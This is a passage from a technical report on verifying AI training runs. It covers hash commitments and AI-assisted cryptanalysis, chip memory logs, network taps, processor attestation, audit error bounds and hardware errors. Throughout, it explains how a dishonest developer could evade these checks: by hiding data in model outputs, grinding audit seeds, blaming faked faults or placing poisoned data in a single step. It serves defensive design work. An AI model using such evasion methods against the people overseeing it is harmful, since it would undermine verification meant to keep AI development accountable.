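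The other attack makes it 200 to 800 times faster to break a version of the AES cipher with 7 of its 10 rounds. It is still far from practical because it takes about 2⁸⁹ operations, according to Cryptography Engineering, and requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choice.

Anthropic reports that an AI model improved attacks on the hash functions Poseidon and SHA-1 by less than a factor of ten, which would remove at most about three bits of strength. This is mildly reassuring about Poseidon, given that the same model made larger gains against HAWK.

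CryptanalysisBench is a benchmark of 191 tasks from six families of cryptographic schemes, including hash functions. Schneier on Security's *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) quotes its main results. Five leading models broke 65 to 86 percent of the schemes with known practical attacks, as well as between 6 and 12 full-strength schemes with no known practical attack.

Matthew Green argues on Cryptography Engineering that ciphers such as AES are deliberately messy, so more intelligence alone may not be enough to break them. He expects more progress against public-key schemes, because they need a neat mathematical structure. By this reasoning, SHA-256 and Keccak should hold up better than HAWK, with Poseidon in between. But Green was judging the models of July 2026, and Anthropic points out that a year earlier, models could not break even the most basic ciphers.

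Both also describe checking as the new bottleneck. Two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to convince themselves that the AES attack was correct. Slow checking offers little protection to commitments, because anyone who finds a collision can confirm it by hashing two files.

AI cryptanalysis is a particular concern for training verification because the prover is an AI developer. Anthropic used a model not available to the public. A dishonest developer could likewise use its best unreleased model to search for collisions and keep any success secret, as the makers of Flame did with their variant of the MD5 attack.

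### How long a commitment lasts

A hash commitment can remain binding after its hash function loses collision resistance. To exploit a collision, a prover must prepare both colliding versions before committing. If a prover committed to a single dataset in 2026 and learned to find collisions in 2032, it would still need a second file that matches the old digest, which is roughly a second-preimage attack. Second preimages have proved much harder to find than collisions. More than 20 years after the first MD5 collisions, the best published preimage attack on MD5 still takes about 2¹²³ computations.

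Whether an old record can be trusted therefore depends mainly on what the prover could do on the day it committed. The verifier must be able to prove that date, for instance by keeping its own copy of the root. Otherwise, a prover could prepare a collision in 2032 and claim the commitment dates from 2026.

Elliptic-curve commitments age differently from hash commitments, because once a prover can compute discrete logarithms, even the commitments it made honestly in the past are no longer binding. Old proofs are less of a concern if the underlying commitments are sound, because a prover that has kept the data can make new proofs with a better system.

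Quantum computers could break the binding of elliptic-curve commitments, but they would weaken hash functions only moderately. According to Ivezic, the best general quantum attacks find a preimage of an n-bit hash in about 2^(n/2) operations and a collision in about 2^(n/3). For a 256-bit digest, that is 2¹²⁸ and about 2⁸⁵ operations. The collision attack would also need an enormous quantum memory.

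A developer can make a record more durable by publishing both a SHA-256 root and a Keccak-256 root of the same data. To cheat, it would then need two datasets that collide under both functions, whose designs have little in common. Publishing both roots requires hashing everything twice.

The protocol can also allow the hash function to be replaced. While the old function is still sound, the prover hashes its stored data with the new one and proves that both roots cover the same data. The verifier must approve each replacement, since a prover could otherwise pick a function it knows how to break. Flock-style systems make replacement more realistic. At the speed Setty reports, proving the SHA-256 hashes for the 810 gigabytes of Llama 3.1 405B's weights would take about nine hours, if each hash covers one 64-byte block.

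Such changes are much easier if the designers have planned for them. Ivezic recalls that Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin declined in February 2026 to build Poseidon permanently into the part of Ethereum that runs programs. Buterin expected Poseidon's design to change, and every new version of Ethereum's software would have had to keep supporting the old design.

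## Tying commitments to chips and networks

A commitment covers only what the prover chose to commit to. Even if a declared run passes every replay and zero-knowledge proof, the developer could have trained a second model in the same building. These checks cannot detect the second run because the developer never committed to any data from it.

A developer could also declare a run that would keep 10,000 chips busy for three months, compute only part of it, fabricate the rest, and use the remaining chip time to train a forbidden model. Spot checks may find the fabricated steps, but the hashes do not show whether the work was done or which machines did it.

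To close this gap, a verifier needs evidence from something the prover does not fully control. Researchers have proposed using logs from the AI chips, hashes of network traffic, or signed statements from processors about the software they run.

### Chips that log their own memory

In Shavit's scheme, chips log snapshots of the weights, and the prover must match each one with a training transcript. This works because a model's weights have to be in the chips' memory during training. At random moments, a chip's firmware (the built-in software that controls it) pauses the chip, copies its share of the weights to the prover's storage and hashes the copy. It keeps the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. The moments are random because a prover that knew them in advance could load harmless weights just in time.

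Inspectors check a chip's serial number, read its log and look for signs of tampering. An undeclared run leaves hashes in the log that match no declared transcript, so inspectors can discover it without knowing where to look. The prover has to keep transcripts of small runs too, because inspectors cannot tell from a hash how large the run was.

Shavit calculates how many inspections this requires. Suppose an agreement bans runs above 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is close to the EU's threshold. A snapshot taken before a run reaches the limit doesn't prove a violation, because the prover might have stopped training at that point. The calculation therefore covers runs of at least twice the limit and counts only snapshots from the second half of each run.

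An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ per day. The second half of the run takes about 115,000 chip-days, or 314 chips for a year. If the prover owns 100,000 chips, a randomly chosen chip is one of those 314 with probability 0.00314. Each chip logs a snapshot every ten days on average, so the probability that it logs none in 30 days is e⁻³, or about 5 percent. A single inspection therefore exposes the run with probability

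q = 0.00314 × (1 − e⁻³) ≈ 0.00298

and a 90 percent chance of catching it requires

ln(1 − 0.9) / ln(1 − q) ≈ 771

inspections a year, or about 63 a month. That is less than 1 percent of the prover's chips.

The prover gains little by doing the same run on more chips in less time. If it uses 3,800 chips for 30 days instead, inspectors have only one month to find the run, but each inspection is about twelve times as likely to succeed. The number of inspections needed depends much more on the size of the run. With the same 100,000 chips, catching runs above 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP takes 60 inspections a year, while catching runs the size of GPT-3 (3.14 × 10²³ FLOP) takes 24,300, so the method is best suited to enforcing limits on the very largest runs.

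Several companies could each lend a few chips to a secret run, so an international verifier would have to treat all the world's chips as a single stock. For ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimates 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

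### What the chipmaker has to guarantee

The calculation assumes that each chip's log is accurate and that nobody can forge the log or its signature. Shavit does not expect the electronics alone to ensure this against a state that has unlimited access to its own chips. He also relies on inspectors to notice tampering, because most hardware attacks visibly damage the chip, but an attack that left no trace would defeat both the electronics and the inspections.

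The verifier also has to trust the chipmaker. Chips in this scheme run only firmware that the chipmaker has signed, so a chipmaker that colluded with the prover could sign a version with a hidden off switch. Shavit recommends open designs for the security component, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, so that outsiders can search them for backdoors. This gives the verifier reason to trust the design, but it does not prove that the manufactured chips match it.

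Inspectors can only sample chips they know about. Shavit proposes an international directory that tracks every chip from the factory to its owner. This is plausible because fewer than two dozen factories could make chips with features of 14 nanometres or smaller in 2023. But the directory has to be very accurate, because in the example above, 314 hidden chips running at full speed would reach the training limit in about a year. Real runs get less out of each chip, but about a thousand hidden chips would probably be enough to reach it in the same time.

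Other gaps are more practical. The firmware has to find the weights in memory, where every training program arranges them differently. AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knows of no reliable way to distinguish such work from training. Until someone finds one, owners would have to exempt some chips, and the guarantee would cover only the rest. The scheme also excludes hundreds of thousands of chips sold before 2023, many of which lack the necessary security features.

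### Hashing the network traffic

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. Stock exchanges and telephone companies already use taps to keep records. Cankaya and colleagues propose traffic-hashing taps on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. These are meant to make an undeclared run useless by preventing the prover from getting the results out, but they do not stop the run itself.

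Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, builds a fuller system around such taps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, published this working draft in 2026. It is meant for rival states, and it works as follows:

1. The tap hashes groups of data packets without interpreting them and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
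2. An optical splitter gives the prover a copy of what the tap sends. The prover recomputes the hashes from its own record of the traffic to make sure that no secrets are leaving.
3. The prover stores the traffic and writes a manifest, a list of what each stretch of it contains.
4. The verifier later picks hashes at random. The prover loads the matching data into a sealed room inside its own data centre.
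5. At least three computers in that room check the data against the hashes, repeat the computation and test whether it followed the rules. The prover trusts one of them, the verifier another and a third party the last.
6. If the computers agree, a short verdict leaves the room, and both sides see exactly what was sent.

Some people call this design the Glass Perimeter, because the two sides' electronics meet only through glass.

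### Why three computers replace one trusted chip

A single computer that both sides trusted would be simpler, but nobody knows how to build one for rival states. Researchers have hidden a backdoor in a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon. The change leaves the circuit layout intact and is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Cankaya adds that nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

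With redundant recomputation, the only computer each side has to trust is its own. If the verifier's computer is uncompromised, the prover cannot get a false record approved, because that computer's result will not match the record. If the prover's computer is uncompromised, the verifier cannot use the verdict to leak secrets, because the prover knows what the verdict should be. Both sides still have to trust the splitters and one-way links, but these contain no logic. The simplest splitter is two glass fibres fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope.

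Repeating AI computations takes fast chips, which are too complex to secure. Cankaya therefore gives the prover and the verifier each a small, simple computer that supervises an untrusted GPU. The verifier's small computer sends its GPU the inputs but withholds the prover's claimed output, so a sabotaged GPU cannot simply return that output. The small computer then compares the two results itself. This protection would fail if the prover produced its false outputs by a secret rule and had hidden the same rule in the verifier's GPU, so the verifier should still buy its chips from an independent source.

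Disagreements are harder to handle, because any of the three computers, including the prover's own, can block a verdict, and a mismatch does not show whether someone cheated or a chip failed. The agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every fault as a violation, but accepting every excuse would make cheating safe. Cankaya wants the parties to test the system for typical faults beforehand and agree on how to investigate them, but does not specify the procedure.

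A verifier could also leak information by faking faults. Each time it deliberately makes its computer disagree, it can signal one bit to the outside, so the parties need to limit how many faults they will tolerate.

### What the taps miss

This design assumes that the tap accurately records traffic on every link. The verifier supplies the tap, but it sits in the prover's building, where the prover could try to replace it or run a cable around it. The system therefore needs guards, cameras, wiring inspections, and sensors for radio and acoustic signals. The tap provides no evidence about data that leaves by another route, and both designs rely on other methods to find hidden data centres.

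A prover could still hide data in traffic on the monitored cables, using the timing of packets or unused parts of their headers. To prevent this, Cankaya and colleagues add a device that rewrites those parts and releases packets on a fixed schedule. Hidden data is harder to remove from the model's own answers. When a verifier replays them approximately, rounding differences between chips leave the prover about 0.1 bits per token in which to hide data. With 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens per second, the prover could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to send out the weights of Llama 3.1 405B in about two days.

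This is a worst case, in which the cluster runs at full capacity and the prover controls every answer. Exact replay would remove most of the leak. By comparison, faked hardware failures could carry only about a thousand bits a day, and leaking the same weights that way would take around 14 million years. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes a design whose main purpose is to set this kind of limit. The verifier records commitments to encrypted traffic and later tests how well a permitted computation predicts randomly chosen outputs, since better predictions leave less room for hidden data.

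A low limit protects well against the theft of a large model but less well against an undeclared run whose results are small. A hidden model that stays in the data centre could still send out a short answer, such as a weapon design. Neither design limits the secret instructions a prover could send in.

Network taps also miss traffic that stays inside the monitored area. Cankaya would draw the boundary around pods of a few hundred AI chips, so the taps would miss everything exchanged within a pod, including data moving between chips in the same server. This suits running a finished model, where requests and answers cross the boundary. But during training the chips constantly exchange gradients, so the verifier would have to either draw the boundary around the whole training cluster, which leaves all of that exchange unobserved, or tap the much faster internal network.

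Nobody has yet shown that passive splitters can reliably tap the internal network between the machines at its speeds under realistic conditions. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya expects the type of fibre that suits taps to become standard, except where the network uses copper, whose signals an optical splitter cannot copy. The zero-knowledge design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues depends on a tap on this network to reveal training steps missing from the record.

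Memory checks could cover part of the gap. The verifier fills a machine's memory with random data and then asks for randomly chosen pieces of it. A machine that answers correctly and quickly has no room left for a hidden model. Fetching the data from elsewhere would take an extra one or two microseconds, while reading the machine's own memory takes about a tenth of a microsecond. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has used this difference to tell one server's memory from another's. The check also interrupts normal work, for tens of minutes if it covers only a pod's working memory and for hours if it includes the disks.

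### Statements signed by a processor

Attestation needs no guards or new cables, at least in principle. Many server processors offer enclaves, like the one that does the replay in AFTUNE, under the name "confidential computing". Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, notes that an enclave can also sign a statement that it ran the code the customer wanted. The verifier accepts this statement because of a chain that starts with the manufacturer:

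1. The manufacturer places a secret key in each chip and signs the matching public key with a root key of its own.
2. When the machine starts, it hashes each layer of software before running it. The combined result is called a measurement.
3. The chip signs the measurement together with a fresh random number from the verifier, so the prover cannot reuse an old statement.
4. The verifier checks both signatures and compares the measurement with the one it expects from the approved training program.

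Measurements often go into a register that software cannot overwrite. It can only add a new hash h to the old value R:

R′ = H(R ‖ h)

The final value depends on every entry and their order, as in the step chains described earlier. A program that tampered with the machine at startup cannot later remove its own hash from the register.

*Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes AICert, a prototype built by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, and the security company Mithril. AICert uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component found in most servers, to record hashes of the firmware, the startup program and important system files. AICert then ties the training code and data to the resulting weights in one signed certificate.

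Aguirre and Millet call this "irrefutable proof" of where a model came from, which is too strong. The prototype covers only fine-tuning on public data in Microsoft's cloud, and it had no outside audit. Its virtual TPM is software that Microsoft runs, so the verifier has to trust Microsoft as well as the processor's manufacturer. Aguirre and Millet also suggest that a verifier could confirm that fine-tuning introduced no backdoors, but they acknowledge that the system cannot yet detect poisoned data. A certificate can show that a model was trained on a particular file, but the verifier still has to check what the file contains.

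A certificate for one run does not rule out another, because a developer can train its declared model on attested machines and a second model on other machines without generating any signatures. Attestation helps find undeclared runs only if every chip has to report its work, as in Shavit's scheme.

### When the secret key does not stay secret

The whole chain depends on the key staying inside the chip, and formal analyses of attestation protocols usually start from this assumption. Since 2025, researchers have published attacks that use physical access to a server to extract attestation keys from confidential-computing processors. SecurityWeek reports that the newest attack also breaks the attestation of Nvidia's GPUs, which relies on those processors. A prover with such a key could sign a certificate for a training run that never happened, and every signature in the chain would be valid.

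Intel acknowledges that someone with direct access to the hardware can attack attestation keys, but considers such attacks outside what its memory encryption protects against. It kept this position after the latest research, in its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD does not plan a fix either, because physical attacks are out of scope for its product, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

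Intel and AMD do repair other flaws. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* lists what operators must do after each disclosed flaw to make their machines' attestations trustworthy again. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* even offers updates for a flaw that requires physical access and that the company considers outside the threat model.

The manufacturers exclude attackers with physical access to the hardware, which is reasonable for their main market. Someone who rents a server from a large cloud company mostly worries about hackers and dishonest employees, and the company guards its buildings. But in training verification, the verifier worries most about the prover, who owns the building and can take a server apart in private.

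Some designers want to add guards, seals and random inspections so that the prover cannot open a machine unnoticed. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, proposes identifying a GPU by tiny physical differences between chips instead of by a stored key. The method recognised chips with up to 100 percent accuracy in small tests. It could stop a prover from passing off one chip as another, but it does not show what program the chip ran.

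Cankaya's system does not depend on attestation. He doubts that rival states would trust commercial manufacturers to resist foreign governments, let alone the manufacturers' own. A manufacturer's root key is especially dangerous because whoever controls it can certify chips that do not exist. If an American company made the chips, a Chinese verifier would have to assume that the US government could obtain such certificates, and an American verifier would have the same worry about Chinese chips.

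### Which method suits which verifier

| | Chip logs and inspections (Shavit) | Network taps (Cankaya) | Attestation (Aguirre and Millet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root of trust | The chipmaker, the chip directory and the inspectors | Each side's own computers, simple optical parts and guards | The manufacturer's root key and, in the prototype, the cloud company |
| Idealisation | A chip that logs honestly and whose signature nobody can forge | An honest tap on every link | A secret key that never leaves the chip |
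| Undeclared runs | Finds large ones on listed chips | Limits what leaves a monitored site | Does not find them |
| Readiness | A design with several unsolved problems | Similar parts exist, but nobody has tested the whole system | Hardware is on sale, and a prototype covers fine-tuning |
| Between rival states | Possible if both accept the chipmaker and the inspections | The best fit, if the physical security holds | Poor |

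A regulator that oversees companies in its own country could start with attestation. It can require the company to keep its servers in a guarded building, inspect them without notice and impose heavy fines for tampering. The regulator probably also trusts the chipmaker more than a foreign government would. Under these conditions, a company that steals a key takes a serious risk, even if the attack is cheap.

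Rival states have better reasons to invest in taps, but taps are far from ready. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would take a small team of engineers a few months. The device that rewrites packets is a particular weak point. The most advanced version so far is a reprogrammed commercial switch, but Cankaya thinks a treaty would need a version built from simpler, fixed circuits, which nobody has made. He wants the whole system to cost less than 10 percent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent.

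States that chose taps would still need something like Shavit's chip directory. Even taps on every cable of every declared data centre would not detect chips in an undeclared one, so the two sides would have to count chips as they leave the factory.

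## Adding up the error terms of a complete protocol

A complete protocol combines commitments, random checks, proofs and signatures, and a dishonest prover benefits if any one of them fails. Cryptographers bound the probability that a verifier accepts a false record by adding up the probabilities of the separate failures. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues did this for their zero-knowledge design and got a total of about 1 in 23,000 for an example in which 1 percent of the steps are false. Nearly all of that total comes from the chance that the random checks miss every false step. The cryptography adds almost nothing to the total while it works, but extra checks do not help if the hash function fails.

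### The bound

Suppose a run has T steps and the prover falsified a fraction f of them. The verifier checks k random steps after the prover has committed to the whole record. In simplified form, the verifier accepts with probability at most

T·b + k·m + (1 − f)ᵏ + (k + 1)·z + s + r

The table gives each term for a run of 100,000 steps with 1,000 checks and 1 percent false steps.

| Term | What goes wrong | Size in the example |
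|---|---|---|
| T·b | The prover opens a commitment to two different values | 6 × 10⁻²⁵ |
| k·m | The verifier checks a false step but misses the false values in it | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ for matrix products, if it checks every layer |
| (1 − f)ᵏ | The verifier checks only honest steps | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| (k + 1)·z | The prover proves a false statement | 3 × 10⁻³⁶ |
| s | The prover works out the verifier's secret seed from its commitment, or someone opens that commitment to another seed | Negligible |
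| r | The pseudorandom choice of steps is predictable, or the prover forges the verifier's signature | Negligible |

The value for b assumes an ideal 256-bit hash and a prover that computes 2⁸⁰ hashes. There are k + 1 proofs because, before training, the verifier also asks for one trial step on data it picks at random. The value for z is 2⁻¹²⁸, a common target in cryptography. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues do not claim that their whole system reaches this target. Even if z were a trillion times larger, though, this term would be far smaller than the sampling error.

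The last row includes a pseudorandom function, which turns the short seed into a long list of positions to check. Without the seed, nobody should be able to tell this list from a truly random one.

### Missed steps

Each random check lands on an honest step with probability 0.99, so 1,000 checks all do so with probability

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 4.3 × 10⁻⁵

By comparison, 2⁻¹²⁸ is about 2.9 × 10⁻³⁹, which is smaller by a factor of more than 10³⁴. Liang and colleagues come close to 2⁻¹²⁸ in their proof of a finished model's test results. They calculate about 127 bits of security, and random challenges contribute an error below 2⁻²⁰⁹. This is possible because they prove one evaluation of the model in full, whereas an audit of training leaves most steps unchecked.

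To reduce the sampling error to 2⁻¹²⁸, the verifier would have to check about 8,800 steps. At the estimated $14,000 per full check, this would cost about $124 million, more than the $100 million training budget. Even 1,000 full checks would cost $14 million.

The team's much cheaper audit, at $326,000, includes only ten full-step checks, which on their own would fail to catch any false step 90 percent of the time. The audit's 10,000 checks of single operations help a lot if every operation in a false step is wrong, but much less if the prover falsified only one operation per step. The 1-in-23,000 error therefore doesn't apply to this cheaper audit.

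### Misses within a step

The verifier does not recompute everything in the steps it selects. For each matrix product it checks 4,605 random entries. If 1 percent of the entries are wrong, it misses all of them with probability

0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵ ≈ 10⁻²⁰

This probability remains tiny after multiplying by 1,000 steps, 126 layers and 21 matrix products per layer. Reaching 2⁻¹²⁸ would take only about twice as many entries. But changes to fewer entries are easier to hide. If only 0.1 percent of the entries are wrong, 4,605 checks miss them all about 1 percent of the time. For attention outputs, the design checks only 500 entries, so it would miss errors in 1 percent of the entries 0.66 percent of the time.

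The total error also depends on how many layers the verifier checks. If each false step has one false layer and the verifier checks half of the layers, then m is at least ½ and k·m is at least 500. A probability bound above 1 provides no information. The team's example does not specify how many layers are checked, so its total is justified only if the verifier checks nearly all of them.

The actual risk is lower than this part of the bound suggests. The bound counts a failure whenever any false step passes its check, but the verifier rejects the run if it catches even one. If the checks are independent, the prover escapes with probability

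(1 − f(1 − m))ᵏ

With 1 percent false steps and m = ½, this is about 0.67 percent. With the 0.66 percent miss rate for attention outputs, it is 0.0046 percent, barely more than the sampling error alone. Checking only some layers weakens the audit considerably, while the smaller attention sample barely weakens it in this example.

### If the hash function fails

If a prover can find suitable collisions, b is close to 1 and the bound becomes useless. For example, the prover could prepare a root that opens both to the weights produced by step 500 and to weights from an undeclared run. It would show the honest weights when the verifier checks step 500 and the undeclared run's weights when the verifier checks step 501. Both checks would pass, and with this one collision the prover could pass an audit of all 100,000 steps.

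A flaw in the proof system can be just as damaging. If a programmer left a value out of the challenge hash and the prover can forge proofs as a result, z is close to 1. More checks reduce the risk of missing false steps, but not the risk from a broken hash or proof system.

### Why the seed must stay hidden

In this design, the verifier publishes only a commitment to its seed before training. It reveals the seed only after it has signed the end of the prover's hash chain, so the prover can no longer change the record. A prover that learned the seed earlier could compute the 1,000 selected steps honestly and falsify the other 99,000.

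The bound covers a prover that tries to work out the seed from the commitment, but not one that steals it from the verifier's computer or bribes an inspector. The verifier must keep the seed secret for the whole run, which may last months. For one variant of their design, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest using a public source of randomness instead. If that source publishes its number only after the record is frozen, there is no secret to steal during training.

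The commitment must also be binding. Otherwise a corrupt inspector could wait for the finished record and then open the commitment to a seed that avoids the false steps. The calculated probabilities also depend on domain separation, which means that the labels for choosing steps, layers and entries must not serve any other purpose, such as generating the random numbers used in training.

If a hash of the finished record selected the steps instead, a prover that can vary the record cheaply could grind for a sample with only honest steps. With 1 percent false steps and 1,000 checks, this would take

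1 / (4.3 × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 23,000

tries on average. If each try requires changing only a random string near the end of the record, a laptop could finish in about a second.

### What the audit would catch

The probability of detecting a violation depends on how many steps it affects. The table shows how often 1,000 random checks would miss different amounts of undeclared data in a 100,000-step run, assuming that checking an affected step always reveals the violation.

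| Violation | False steps | Probability of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training on twice the declared data | 50,000 | 10⁻³⁰¹ |
| Training on 10 percent more data than declared | About 9,100 | 4 × 10⁻⁴² |
| Undeclared data in 1 percent of steps | 1,000 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Undeclared data in 0.1 percent of steps | 100 | 37% |
| Undeclared data in one step | 1 | 99% |

A regulator concerned only with total compute needs far fewer checks. If a prover uses ten times the declared data, two random checks of the input data catch it with 99 percent probability. If it uses 10 percent more than declared, 49 checks are enough. The network tap can count extra training steps. If the model is wider than declared, its initial weights do not fit the declared Merkle tree, so a single opening can expose it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that such an audit would cost $15,000 to $25,000.

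A small amount of poisoned data is much harder to find. Research cited in *Training Witnesses* suggests that the number of poisoned texts an attacker needs stays nearly constant as training runs grow, so their share of the data shrinks. A batch of one million tokens has room for about a thousand texts of a thousand tokens each, so all the poison might fit into one step. It may work less well there than spread over the run, but 1,000 checks would catch that step only 1 percent of the time, or about 0.1 percent if the run had a million steps. The near-certain detection that *Training Witnesses* reports was for attacks spread uniformly over the training data.

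A 1 percent chance of detection deters a prover only if the penalty is about 100 times what it gains by cheating. If the prover includes poisoned data in its declared dataset and trains on it as declared, replaying the training steps will reveal nothing wrong, so the verifier has to inspect the data too.

### What the bound leaves out

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues analyse proofs made one after another in a single audit. They make no claim about audits that run at the same time and share components such as a hash function or public parameters. Protocols that are secure on their own can be insecure when run together, for example if a dishonest party can relay messages from one session to another. Several governments might want to audit the same run at once, so a treaty would need a security proof that also covers simultaneous audits.

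The bound also has no term for the risk that the prover forges the network tap's tags. The tap computes these tags from the traffic with a keyed hash, so that a verifier without the key cannot test guesses about the content. In the basic design, only the prover and the tap hold the key. A prover that could use it freely might produce valid tags for traffic that never crossed the cable, and so support a record of a computation that never took place. Moving the key into an enclave would mean trusting the enclave's manufacturer instead.

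The prover must also still have the data that the verifier asks for. Under the design, the prover keeps copies of the weights only for the last 100 steps, which take up 81 terabytes for Llama 3.1 405B. Keeping them for all 100,000 steps would take 81 petabytes. If the verifier asks about a step whose weights were not kept, the prover has to recreate that step exactly from an older checkpoint.

The alternative is to audit the run in short windows, each with its own seed, and finish each audit before the prover deletes the data. The verifier must reject the run if the prover cannot open a selected step. If the verifier picked a replacement step, the prover could report a disk failure whenever the sample included a false step. The team has not calculated an error bound for this variant, and the figure of 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ does not apply to it.

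### Hardware errors that look like cheating

The completeness guarantee assumes that the prover's chips give exactly the same result when they repeat a step. Deterministic software alone cannot ensure this, because chips sometimes compute incorrectly. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes silent data corruption, in which a hardware fault produces a wrong result without any error signal.

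One wrong number changes the Merkle root of the table that contains it. When the prover later repeats the step correctly, its result no longer matches the root it published, so the verifier cannot distinguish an honest prover from one that invented the step.

Nobody knows exactly how common these errors are. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume one per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, or about 100 to 1,000 in a run of ten million GPU-hours. The errors that companies notice are much rarer. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Meta attributed six interruptions to silent corruption during 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs, or one per 3.5 million GPU-hours. Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) attributes 37 interruptions of a job on about 32,000 GPUs to silent corruption or other numerical problems.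 These counts leave out errors that nobody noticed, so the true rate is probably higher.

The calculation that gives the chance of catching a dishonest prover also gives the chance of failing an honest one. Suppose hardware errors affect committed values in 100 of an honest prover's 100,000 steps. A verifier that checks 1,000 steps will find at least one mismatch 63 percent of the time. If errors affect 1,000 of the prover's steps, the verifier will almost certainly find a mismatch. If they affect only six, the prover will still fail about 6 percent of the time.

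If the verifier excuses 100 mismatches as hardware errors, the prover can falsify 100 steps and attribute the mismatches to the chips. That might be enough for a poisoning attack, but not to hide a large amount of compute.

The verifier could look for patterns in the mismatches, since real errors should be related to known faults rather than to what the prover would gain. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) attributes most of these errors to hidden defects that appear only under certain conditions or after long use. Meta (2025) reports about one such fault per thousand devices, which would mean about 16 faulty chips in a cluster of 16,000. A mismatch is easier to excuse if inspectors can trace it to a chip that repeats the error.

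But this kind of diagnosis is difficult. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang et al.), a study of faulty GPUs in ByteDance's training clusters, found that hardware faults often look like software problems and that standard tests miss some of these faults. A dishonest prover could also keep a chip it knows to be defective and blame false steps on it.

It would be better to catch errors before the prover commits to them. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd and Wiesner, 2026) describes a method that detects suspicious weight updates and repeats the latest step when it finds one. The method limited the damage in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Xia and colleagues found that some errors in the attention calculation barely affect the loss at first but do the most lasting harm, so their system computes that part twice and monitors the rest.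 This slowed training by 1.65 to 6.76 percent on two small models.

Both methods are meant to detect errors that harm training, but a verifier that requires exact matches also rejects runs with harmless errors. A prover could catch more errors by computing every step twice and comparing the results, but this would roughly double the computation needed for training, and a defective chip might make the same error both times.

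## Automated protocol analysis when the hash function is imperfect

A protocol can fail even if its hash function, signatures and proofs all work, for example when an attacker takes a message from one audit and uses it in another. Computer programs can search for such failures and sometimes prove there are none. These programs nearly always treat the hash function as perfect, so in 2023 Cheval and colleagues extended two of them to cover collisions and other weaknesses. Researchers have used such programs to find serious flaws in attestation protocols, but nobody appears to have applied them to a protocol for verifying AI training.

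### Messages as terms

In the symbolic model, which goes back to a 1981 paper by Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao, a message is a term built from names and function symbols rather than a string of bits. The term senc(m, k), for example, stands for the message m encrypted with the key k. Equations specify everything that anyone can do with such terms. The equation

sdec(senc(m, k), k) = m

means that someone who has the key can decrypt the message. If no other equation mentions senc, an attacker without k can never learn anything about m from the encrypted message.

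The attacker can read, block and alter every message on the network, and build new ones from the terms it knows. An analyst models a dishonest participant by giving the attacker that participant's secret keys.

Automated protocol analysis usually models a hash as a function symbol H that appears in no equation. H(x) and H(y) are then equal only if x and y are equal, so there are no collisions. Nobody can recover x from H(x), or extend a hash without knowing its input. Because the modeled hash function is perfect by definition, the analysis misses every attack that depends on a flaw in the real one.

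### What the tools take in and return

ProVerif and Tamarin are two of the most widely used tools. The user describes the protocol, the attacker and the property to check. In Tamarin, the protocol is a set of rules, each consisting of what a participant needs before taking a step, a label for the step, and what the step produces. The property is a logical formula about the labels, such as "if the verifier accepted data from a device, the device sent that data earlier".

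ProVerif takes a protocol description in a small language for communicating processes and works mostly automatically. Tamarin also lets the user inspect an unfinished proof and guide it. *Understanding the Usability of Cryptographic Verification Tools* (2026) points out that users of both tools have to translate an informal protocol into a formal one and interpret the result themselves.

A run of Tamarin can end with a proof or with an attack trace that lists the attacker's steps, or it can run out of time or memory. Tamarin allows any number of participants, sessions and messages. *Less Effort, Shorter Proofs* (2026) explains that this makes protocol analysis undecidable, meaning that no program can solve every case. The user can often help Tamarin finish by changing the order of the search or by suggesting intermediate results to prove first.

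### Attacks that a perfect hash hides

When two computers set up a secure connection, they often exchange a few messages and then each sign a hash of the whole conversation. If an attacker has altered a message, the two sides have seen different conversations, so the hashes should differ.

*Transcript Collision Attacks* (Bhargavan and Leurent, 2016) showed that this check needs collision resistance, not just second-preimage resistance. An attacker between the two sides can alter the messages in both directions and put meaningless bytes in fields that the recipient ignores. If the attacker chooses these bytes so that the two resulting conversations have the same hash, each side's signature is valid for the other's conversation. Both sides then believe they have a private connection, but the attacker can read and change everything. Many engineers had kept MD5 in such protocols for years after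 its first collisions because they believed that, with fresh random numbers in each conversation, second-preimage resistance was enough.

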